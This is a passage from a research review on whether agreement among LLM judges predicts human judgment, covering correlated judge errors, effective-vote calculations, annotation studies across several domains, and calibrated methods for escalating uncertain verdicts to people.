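Kohli measured shared error directly in a panel of nine LLM judges from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Llama 4, and one model each from the Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of AlphaNLI, MNLI and SNLI. In MNLI and SNLI, the label is whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common of the item's 100 human labels.

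Kohli converted the error correlations into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey sampling. If the errors of n judges correlate at φ on average, then averaging their votes removes only as much random variation as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent votes would. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Nine judges with independent errors would be worth nine votes, and nine with identical errors would be worth one. As n grows, the result approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. Adding more judges of the same kind could therefore never bring the panel up to three votes. By the same formula, two judges with this correlation are worth 1.44 votes.

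The results were similar on the other datasets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes, nine LLMs | Effective votes, ten human labels | Accuracy of panel vote | Accuracy of best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 5.79 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 4.78 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 4.03 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
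| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | not measured | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel barely beat its best member on MNLI and did worse than its best member everywhere else, though identifying that member requires human labels. If the members' errors had been independent, a panel of judges this accurate should have been right on about 94% of the MNLI items.

Unanimous agreement among the judges was still a useful sign that a label was right, but not a guarantee. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. On the other 681 items, the majority label was right 63.1% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, their unanimous labels would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time, but Kohli found that 9.1% were wrong. These results come from nine judges, while the agreement check uses only two.

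Some of the shared errors may reflect real ambiguity. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, but on 22 of these, no label was chosen by even half the people. Ambiguity explains only part of the problem, because on 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5, the panel's value barely changed, staying between 2.15 and 2.17 votes each time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the error correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. In each test, however, all nine judges got the same prompt, so the results don't show what would happen if each judge had a different one, which is closer to what Shen and colleagues did with a single model.

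### Brand names are a poor guide

The two same-company pairs in Kohli's panel had error correlations of about 0.44 on MNLI, compared with an average of 0.389 for the other pairs. But the three most correlated pairs were all models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.564). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest correlation, 0.161. By the formula, Gemini and Claude together count as 1.25 votes, while Gemini and Llama 4 Scout count as 1.72.

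Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 votes, slightly less than the average of 2.09 for all sets of seven. Kohli's explanation is that the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) similarly reports that a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did.

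A judge's model family can still matter for particular biases. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested panels drawn from four model families and found that judges from each family favoured their own family's responses. Two judges from the candidate system's family could agree because they both prefer its style.

### People and larger panels

Ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine LLMs. By the same formula, this implies an average error correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.16 between people. The comparison favours people somewhat, because Kohli treated annotators as interchangeable, drawing ten labels per item from the pool of 100 instead of following individuals. The most common human label was also the standard, so a mistake that most people made couldn't count as an error.

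Kohli points out that all the tasks involved choosing between labels or responses, so the amount of error judges share might differ for open-ended writing. The results also apply only to these nine models, and more radical changes to the prompts, such as adding worked examples or assigning each judge a persona, might have had more effect.

A larger panel didn't help. Li and colleagues ran 32 judges on the same three datasets and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.43 to 0.49. However, they showed that this number depends on how error is defined. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% between three labels, a judge that picks the second label and one that picks the third are both counted as wrong, even though they disagree. When they instead measured how closely the panel's mix of labels matched the human mix, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3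 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels.

Some estimates use the correlation between judges' scores instead of their errors. This makes judges look less independent than they are, because their scores also correlate when they are right. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports that the scores of 13 judges had average correlations of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.71 on three datasets, and concludes that no panel could be worth more than about 2.0 independent judges on the first two or 1.4 on the last.

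### Better models make more similar mistakes

Judges from different companies might share errors because the models themselves do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on Helm, averaged across pairs of models. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

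Agreeing on wrong answers more often than chance is only weak evidence that two models aren't independent. Two people working separately would do the same, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

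Kim and colleagues then used regression to see which pairs of models overlapped most. More accurate models had more similar errors on both leaderboards, but accuracy mattered more than a shared company only on Helm. There, one standard deviation more accuracy in either model went with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement on errors, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a company. On the Hugging Face questions, the same increase in accuracy went with about 1.4 points more agreement, compared with 6.6 for sharing a company and 7.6 for sharing a base architecture.

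Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to what an LLM judge does. They had twenty models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. Part of this correlation comes from noise in the human ratings, which affects every model's measured errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

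In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied how agreement between models relates to their capability. They used a variant of Cohen's kappa, which compares observed agreement with expected agreement. The observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to every option. The expected agreement is the value for two unrelated models with the same accuracies, whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. The measure is therefore zero for unrelated models, whatever their accuracy.

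Goel and colleagues applied the similarity measure to 130 models on two difficult benchmarks. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, especially among models trained to follow instructions. Models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. Mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys could explain some of it, because accurate models would all be marked wrong on the same questions.

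If the trend has continued, replacing two old judges with two better ones would mean fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them would be common to both judges, and the agreement check can't detect those.

The same problem arises between a judge and the system it evaluates. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. These correlations don't prove that similarity caused the higher marks. But if a judge and the candidate system share a factual error, the judge will probably mark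 the wrong answer as correct, and so will a second judge with the same error.

### Methods that aren't language models

A word-overlap metric such as ROUGE can't misread an article the way a language model does, so its errors should be less closely related to an LLM judge's. But such metrics are often inaccurate. If an LLM judge's scores correlate with human scores at 0.8, the metric's correlate at 0.2, and their errors are unrelated, R is only 0.16. A threshold of 0.4 would then reject the LLM judge's scores even though they were good. The two methods could still share some errors, for instance if both favoured longer summaries.

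Classifiers may not be independent enough of LLM judges either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that two classifier-like models that write no text made many of the same mistakes as LLM judges, although one was a fine-tuned language model.

Short computer programs are another option. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had GPT-4o write 30 programs that scored answers on qualities such as structure, readability and relevance. On a question-answering dataset, their method for combining scores from a panel of LLM judges had about 11% less error than a majority vote. When they added eight of the programs to the panel, the method had 15.2% less error than a majority vote, so the programs may have helped a little. But Zhao and colleagues used human-labelled data to choose which programs to add, and they did not report how strongly the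 programs' errors correlated with the LLMs'.

### Attempts to reduce shared error

CARE was designed mainly to remove shared error after the judges have given their scores. It finds patterns common to many judges' scores and treats the strongest as quality and the others as shared biases, such as a preference for long answers. It then weights each judge by how closely its scores follow the quality pattern. This needs no human labels if the strongest pattern really is quality. If that pattern is a shared mistake, CARE will treat the mistake as quality, so Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings when there is doubt.

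In tests with 11 to 20 small open models as judges, CARE had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets. Its error was 12.75% below a majority vote's on average and 26.8% below in the best case. In that best case, simple averaging achieved most of the same gain, and CARE's error was about 9% lower than averaging's. On six classification and preference datasets, one version of CARE always beat a majority vote, but another did worse than the vote on three. Kohli tested older ways of combining votes, and the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Kohli expected methods like CARE to face the same limit but did not test them.

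Another approach is to choose judges that make different mistakes. Li and colleagues tested this on the three language datasets and a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. The best replacements made the panels' errors 25% to 56% more varied, by a measure based on how many distinct patterns the errors formed, and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed judges ranked in the top six for accuracy and their replacements ranked 15th or lower, so a weaker judge was more useful than a stronger one that repeated the other judges' mistakes.

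The gain in accuracy was small, and Li and colleagues used human labels to find the best replacements. Greater variety doesn't guarantee better results, since judges can also differ by making different mistakes. In the fact-checking study, the best combination of a large judge and a separate checking process reached only 186 correct verdicts, the same number as a smaller judge alone.

None of these methods makes two judges independent, but some pairs in Kohli's panel were much less correlated than others. Finding a good pair takes some human labels, but the number needn't be large, at least for an average over many judges. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 to 300 labelled items.

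## Does agreement predict human judgment in later studies?

Later studies support using low agreement between LLM judges to find tasks they judge poorly. They give much less support for accepting the scores when agreement is high. None of them repeats Shen and colleagues' test, which gave one model two prompts. Most use several models as judges, and they compare whole tasks, criteria or single items.

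### Ten software-annotation tasks

The best evidence for the check comes from software engineering. In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024), Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues gave six language models ten annotation tasks that people had already done for earlier studies. The tasks included rating one-sentence summaries of code and deciding whether two functions did the same job. The models got nearly the same instructions as the human raters, plus a few worked examples.

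The table gives the average Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of models, between models and people, and between pairs of people. It covers the three strongest models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

| Task | Model–model | Human–model | Human–human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two functions share goals | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Whether two functions share operations | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
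| Accuracy of a code summary | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Adequacy of a code summary | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Conciseness of a code summary | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Whether two functions share effects | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Similarity of two code summaries | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Fit between a variable's name and value | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Causal statements in software requirements | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
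| Static-analysis warnings | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Across the ten tasks, model–model agreement had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with human–model agreement, which is just significant at the 5% level.

Checking whether the models agreed with each other was most useful on static-analysis warnings. Static-analysis tools scan code for likely bugs, and the task was to decide whether a later code change had dealt with a warning. Two people agreed at 0.80, so the task was clear enough for humans. The models agreed with people at only 0.15 and with each other at 0.12. A researcher with no human labels could have learned from the 0.12 alone that the models were unfit for this task. The high agreement between people would have suggested that the models were suited to it.

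Conciseness is the counterexample, because the models agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.74 but with people at only 0.21. Ahmed and colleagues point out that people agreed with each other at only 0.24, so inconsistent human ratings explain part of the gap. If models and people were rating the same quality and differed only through random error, a model and a person should agree at about the square root of 0.74 × 0.24, or 0.42. This estimate is rough because the formula is meant for correlations, not alphas. The actual agreement was half that, so the models probably shared a standard of conciseness that people did not.

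The overall correlation depends heavily on the two tasks at the bottom of the table. Without them it falls to 0.42, which is not distinguishable from zero with only eight tasks. With all ten, the approximate 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.91. Agreement separated the two tasks that models did badly on from most of the others, but it predicted performance poorly among the other eight.

### Replacing one human rating

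Ahmed and colleagues turned their result into a rule. A researcher first runs several strong models on the whole dataset. If their average agreement is above 0.5, the researcher replaces one human rating per item with a model's. If agreement is lower, the researcher does this only for the items on which the model is most confident.

The study tested replacement by replacing randomly chosen human ratings with GPT-4's and checking whether agreement among the raters changed significantly. Eight of the ten tasks passed the 0.5 threshold. On seven of them, GPT-4 could replace one human rating on every item. On the eighth, rating the similarity of two code summaries, it could do so on only half the items. The two tasks that failed the threshold also failed the full replacement test, so the threshold predicted the result correctly on nine of the ten tasks.

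That record is good, but Ahmed and colleagues chose the 0.5 threshold after seeing the same ten tasks. No task had model–model agreement between 0.39 and 0.66, so a threshold of 0.4 or 0.65 would have led to the same decisions. They acknowledge that 0.5 may not work elsewhere.

The rule is also more modest than Shen and colleagues' proposal, because people still supply the other ratings. With three ratings per item, replacing one saves a third of the human work. Conciseness passes this test even though the models matched people poorly, because the human raters also disagreed with each other and GPT-4 only had to agree with them about as well as they did. Ahmed and colleagues do not recommend removing all the human raters. GPT-4 sometimes contradicted the human majority even on the items where it was most confident, except on the three tasks about pairs of functions. They also warn that replacing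 more than one rater could make a panel look more reliable than it is, because models agree strongly with each other.

The study used 2024 models, and current ones may handle causal statements and static-analysis warnings well. If so, repeating the study with them would remove the two low points that produce most of the correlation.

Low agreement has been a useful warning outside software too. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) tested seven models on identifying six features of synchrony, such as people moving together, in ethnographic texts. The average kappa was 0.233 between models and 0.573 between people, and the models agreed less than people did on all six features. The models' annotations were often wrong, particularly for features on which people also agreed poorly.

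### Settling a dispute between human studies

Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, used agreement among judges to investigate which of two conflicting repetitions of a human evaluation to believe. They took three published human evaluations, each of which other teams had repeated twice. In every case, one repetition matched the original results and the other contradicted them.

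Huidrom and Belz assembled twelve groups of three or four open models to stand in for the human raters. On each of the five criteria across the three evaluations, the groups agreed with one another, with the original study and with the same repetition. For meeting summaries, the groups' average scores for each system correlated at 0.91 or more with each other, 0.89 to 0.97 with the original study, 0.94 to 0.98 with one repetition, and −0.15 to 0.06 with the other. Huidrom and Belz suspect that a coding error in the repetition with near-zero correlations matched scores to the wrong summaries.

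This is a sensible use of LLM judges, but the evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Each correlation compares only three, five or seven sets of texts. The seven sets of meeting summaries include one written by people, which the original raters scored at 4.70 out of 5, while no system scored above 3.52. Without the human-written set, the groups' correlations with the original study fall to between 0.21 and 0.57, calculated from the published averages. Their correlations with the matching repetition stay higher, at 0.54 to 0.84. The nine groups used for the meeting summaries also drew on just six models, so many of them shared members.

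Huidrom and Belz require the judges to agree with each other, strongly agree with one human study, and strongly disagree with another. Where two human studies already agreed with each other, the judges' results were a further reason to distrust the third. The five comparisons included no case where the judges agreed with each other but contradicted all the human results, so what to do in that case was not tested.

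### Texts that divide both models and people

Agreement can also be measured on single items, and a rule might then send only the disputed ones to people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether models and people have trouble with the same texts. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and labeled each one yes or no themselves. Thirteen LLMs labeled the same texts using the same written instructions.

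The measure of disagreement among the models is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share that answer yes. It is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the average was 0.075 for texts on which all three people agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they split. A value of 0.250 corresponds to about two of the thirteen models dissenting. The averages in the other seven studies were nearly the same, at 0.085 and 0.239.

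Disagreement among models therefore predicts fairly well which texts people will find hard. But when people already disagree about a text, one more person's opinion may not settle it. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one study, agreement between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with people. A team whose judges disagree might benefit from fixing the instructions before paying for labels.

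The finding is less helpful for texts the models agree on, because the models can all be wrong, as Kohli's nine judges sometimes were.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports a similar problem with predictions of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. The predictions were judged against what users did, not against human opinion. Sixteen votes from one model were worth only about two independent votes. Accepting only the cases where two models' panels were each unanimous raised kappa to 0.39 but left just 21% of the tests. According to the study, consensus among such judges is persuasive and repeatable without being good evidence.

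### Subjective and verifiable criteria

Whether agreement is trustworthy may depend on what the judges are scoring. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared three criteria on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored each answer. Task quality was verifiable because it concerned requirements a rater could check. Mukherjee and colleagues classed the other two criteria, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (made-up content), as subjective.

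| Criterion | Judge–judge | Human–human | Judge–human | Judge–human as a share of human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On linguistic acceptability, the LLM judges agreed with each other as much as people did, to two decimal places, but a judge and a person agreed much less than two people did. The agreement between judges was therefore not enough to show that they could replace human raters. On task quality, most of the gap between judge-person and person-person agreement disappeared.

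An LLM judge compared with the average of three raters has an advantage over a person compared with one colleague, because averaging partly cancels out individual raters' quirks. On task quality, the judges' correlation with the three-rater average was 0.519, higher than the 0.474 between two people, but their correlation with individual raters was 0.418.

The table avoids this problem by using only pairs of individuals. Mukherjee and colleagues also ran a matched comparison. They set aside one rater, averaged the other two, and compared both the held-out rater and each judge with that average. They report the results as angles, which convert to correlations on task quality of about 0.55 for the held-out rater and 0.49 for the typical judge. On linguistic acceptability, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.25.

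Averaging several judges helped, and two were enough to match one person on task quality. On the subjective criteria, the average of all five still fell short of one person, reaching about 0.38 (versus 0.43) for linguistic acceptability and 0.41 (versus 0.44) for hallucinations. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never quite close the gap.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compared LLM judges with a held-out human rater on code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. The best judges from the original studies scored lower overall than the human rater.

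The results are consistent with LLM judges doing better on verifiable criteria, but Mukherjee and colleagues included only one such criterion. Their division between verifiable and other criteria is also debatable, since a rater can often check whether an answer contains made-up facts. The gap between judge–judge and judge–human agreement also varied widely by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu.

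The result was worse on a second dataset, where LLM judges and people chose the better answer in 2,430 pairs of answers to community health questions. The judges' kappa was 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. A threshold of 0.4 for kappa between judges would have accepted choices that barely matched human preferences. The dataset has no separate scores for each human rater, so agreement among people can't be measured.

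LLM judges that agree with each other on matters of interpretation sometimes also match human judgment well. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three LLM judges and three people rated the stance of 200 texts. Correlations averaged 0.79 between judges and 0.77 between people, and the median judge rating correlated with the median human rating at 0.85. Medians are less noisy than individual ratings, so the 0.85 does not mean that a judge matched a person better than another person would.

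### When judges repeat each other's errors

Rao and Callison-Burch found shared errors across a wider range of material. Their seven datasets, or panels, cover learner essays, conversations, assistant replies and long answers to questions, scored mainly on rating scales. The judges were Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and three inexpensive 2026 LLMs from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

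On all seven panels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. The measure was a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. On the learner essays, kappa averaged 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels. On the assistant replies, the figures were 0.66 and 0.31.

Rao and Callison-Burch then picked the 12 errors Jev was most confident about on each panel, 84 in total, and checked whether the three LLMs gave the same wrong answers. They did in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have matched, because some wrong answers are common anyway. More expensive models from the same companies did barely better, repeating Jev's errors in 95% of their verdicts.

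Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the labels, since human raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 items from panels with several raters. The 96% figure shows that a second judge would have caught very few of these particular errors, which is a serious problem for the agreement check. It doesn't show how often an agreed verdict is wrong, which is what a developer who sees two judges agree would want to know. If Jev were almost always right when confident, the other judges could repeat nearly all of its rare errors and agreement would still be trustworthy.

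### Human-rights cases and two small judges

Two smaller studies also report that LLM judges agree with each other more than with people, though one result is much clearer than the other. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 analysed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated the analyses, using the court's own reasoning as a reference.

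On comprehensiveness, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. The judges' Spearman correlations with the students' average were 0.16, 0.24 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

Their conclusion may be too harsh on the judges. The students gave nearly every analysis a high score, and 87% of their comprehensiveness ratings were within a point of each other. Alpha was low because the scores varied so little. With an alpha of 0.09 between individuals, the average of three students is a noisy standard. Even a judge that perfectly matched the students' common view would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with that average. The judges and the students also ranked the three prompts that Raina and colleagues tested with GPT-5.4 in the same order, so either group's scores would have been enough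 for choosing a prompt.

On conciseness, the judges' alpha fell by 0.33 to 0.08, but their correlations with the students stayed about the same, at 0.23 to 0.28. Alpha fell partly because DeepSeek scored generously and Claude strictly, which lowers alpha but not a rank correlation. A check based on alpha would have treated the two criteria very differently, while one based on rank correlation might not have.

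Tiwari's study of two small open judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, has much more reliable human scores. Nine people rated 300 responses from a small GPT-2 model, and their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. That is unusually high, perhaps because many responses from such a weak model were plainly bad. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.531 with each other, but at only 0.275 (LLaMA) and 0.340 (Qwen) with the human average.

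Noise in the human ratings can't explain that gap. The formula that relates agreement to accuracy gives a correlation of 0.48 between the two judges' errors. Without shared error, judges this inaccurate would have had an agreement of only 0.09. An agreement threshold of 0.5 would have accepted both judges, although LLaMA overrated the responses by an average of 23 points out of 100. These are small models from 2024, and stronger judges would probably be more accurate, but the example shows that even two models from different companies can produce a false pass.

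### Higher agreement or better prediction?

Readers of these studies can easily confuse two questions. The first is whether judges agree with each other more than they agree with people. The second is whether judges match people better in the cases where the judges agree more with each other. A developer who uses the agreement check needs a yes to the second question, but most of the contrary evidence concerns the first.

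Judges usually agree more with each other than with people. This alone does not make their agreement useless, because noisy human scores would produce the same pattern even if the judges were perfect. On four of Rao and Callison-Burch's six panels with several raters, the judges matched the labels at least as well as individual raters matched the average of the other raters. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, the models agreed more with each other than with people on nine of the ten tasks, but their agreement still helped predict how well they matched people.

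Ahmed and colleagues tested directly whether agreement predicts human judgment, and published figures from some of the other studies allow rough tests. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, the judges agreed most on task quality, where they also matched people best. After correction for random error in the ratings, the judges' correlations with the raters' common view are about 0.35 on linguistic acceptability, 0.40 on hallucinations and 0.61 on task quality. With those values, the formula for R gives error correlations of 0.27, 0.23 and 0.26, respectively.

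The amount of shared error was thus about the same on all three criteria, and agreement rose mainly because accuracy rose. The check should work under these conditions. But three criteria are too few to show that shared error usually stays constant, and it varied a lot across the systems that Shen and colleagues studied.

In Rao and Callison-Burch's seven panels, changing one judge or dropping one dataset could reverse a developer's conclusion about whether agreement between judges predicts agreement with the labels. The Spearman correlation between the two kinds of agreement is 0.38 when the judges are the three LLMs and Jev. Replacing Jev with Perplexity's Decider, another classifier-like model, raises the correlation to 0.96. Most of the difference comes from the panel of assistant replies, where the group with Jev agreed strongly but matched the labels poorly. Without that panel, the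 correlation for the group with Jev rises from 0.38 to 0.70.

In the human-rights study, agreement did not predict accuracy across the two criteria. Tiwari reports agreement between the judges only for the full set of responses, so Tiwari's study can show a false pass but not whether agreement predicts accuracy across question types.

| Study | Level | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Task | 10 tasks, 3 models | Agreement predicted human–model agreement (Spearman 0.65), but mostly because of two tasks |
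| Huidrom and Belz | System averages | 5 comparisons of 3 to 7 sets of texts, 12 groups of judges | Judges agreed with each other and with the same two of three human studies each time |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Single text | 1,400 texts, 13 models | Models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided people |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Criterion | 3 criteria, 1,182 answers, 5 judges | Judge–human agreement was 58% and 66% of the human level on subjective criteria and 88% on a verifiable one |
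| Rao and Callison-Burch | Dataset and single item | 7 panels, 4 judges at a time | Judges agreed more with each other than with labels on every panel; LLMs repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors |
| Raina and colleagues | Criterion | 2 rating scales, 22 cases, 3 judges | Judge agreement was 0.41 and 0.08, with similar weak correlations with people |
| Tiwari | Whole dataset | 300 responses, 2 judges | Judges correlated at 0.531 with each other and at 0.275 and 0.340 with people |

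## How else can one decide when people are needed?

The agreement check uses no human labels, so it can't detect an error that both methods make. The alternatives all use some human labels to measure how often the judge and people differ. A team can use those labels to decide which verdicts to accept, to estimate how well the judge's scores correlate with human scores, to test whether the judge could replace a human rater, or to correct an average score.

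### Accepting only confident verdicts

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for LLM judges that pick the better of two responses. The judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is high enough, and a verdict counts as correct if it matches the preference of most human annotators. The user chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the acceptable risk of exceeding that rate.

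1. Show the judge a few of one annotator's past preferences and ask it to predict that annotator's choice on a new pair. Repeat with other annotators' preferences, up to five in all.
2. Average the probabilities the judge gives to each response. The response with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence score.
3. Collect human preferences for a calibration set drawn from the same source as the pairs to be judged.
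4. Start with a very high confidence threshold and lower it in steps. At each step, count how often the accepted verdicts differ from the human ones, and calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate.
5. Stop when the limit exceeds α, and use the last threshold that passed.

If *k* of *n* accepted verdicts in the calibration set are wrong, the upper limit is the largest error rate *u* for which

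Pr(Binomial(n, u) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

With α and δ both at 0.1, a threshold passes if it accepts 22 calibration pairs with no disagreements, 38 with one, or 78 with four.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Pr(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α.

The 90% figure is an average over all accepted verdicts, so the judge could be right much less often on some unusual kinds of pair.

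To save money, Jung and colleagues start with a cheap judge. When its confidence on a pair falls below a threshold, they pass the pair to a stronger judge. They fit each judge's threshold to the calibration pairs that earlier judges left undecided, and they divide δ equally among the judges. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the pair gets no verdict, and the user can send it to people.

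Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, using 500 calibration labels and a target of 90% agreement, and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all verdicts accepted | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.9 taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold fitted without a margin for sampling error | 57.7% | 47.5% |
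| Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, with the full method | 55.7% | 90.8% |

With δ at 0.1, the full method met the target about as often as it should, but it left 44% of the pairs undecided. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, it judged 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91.0% of runs. These results are for judges from 2024, and stronger ones would probably leave fewer pairs undecided.

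Old calibration labels may not apply to a developer's new system. When Jung and colleagues calibrated their method on responses from some chatbots and tested it on responses from others, it still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. At a target of 90%, though, it judged only 31.8% of pairs. The unseen chatbots came from the same collection as those used for calibration, so a much better new system would be a harder test.

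The items that were hard for the models were also harder for people, as in Nakamura and colleagues' study. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority response on the undecided pairs, compared with 90.2% on the pairs the judges decided.

### Using agreement as the confidence score

The confidence score in *Trust or Escalate* already measures agreement, because it falls when the judge's verdict changes with the examples in the prompt. Those examples normally show real annotators' preferences, but as a control, Jung and colleagues also gave GPT-4 examples with randomly assigned preferences. On one dataset of chatbot responses, the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and actual agreement with people) was 0.217 for GPT-4's own probability, 0.113 with random preferences and 0.095 with real ones. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on real preferences, so imitating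 real annotators may not be the main reason the score works.

Later methods keep the calibration step but change the confidence score or the task. *SCOPE* (2026) combines the judge's preferences under both orders of the two responses, which is similar to checking agreement between two prompts. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a model to rank verdicts by confidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends the approach to factual questions and has the judge look up evidence when it is uncertain. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) handles more than two responses by producing a shortlist, then picking one response only if it can certify the choice.

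The same procedure could work with Shen and colleagues' two prompts, although neither they nor Jung and colleagues tried it. The confidence score would be the gap between an output's RTS and MCQ scores. The rule would first accept only outputs with identical scores, then also those one point apart, and so on. The team would also have to define what counts as a match with the human score. If a match meant being within one point, the procedure would guarantee that at least 90% of the accepted scores are that close.

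Such a guarantee would still hold despite shared errors, because the human labels would reveal them. Shared errors would make the rule accept fewer outputs, or none. For example, about 29 of the 319 unanimous labels from Kohli's nine judges on MNLI were wrong, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at just under 12% with δ at 0.1. Even unanimous agreement among nine judges would fail a 90% target, though it would pass an 85% one.

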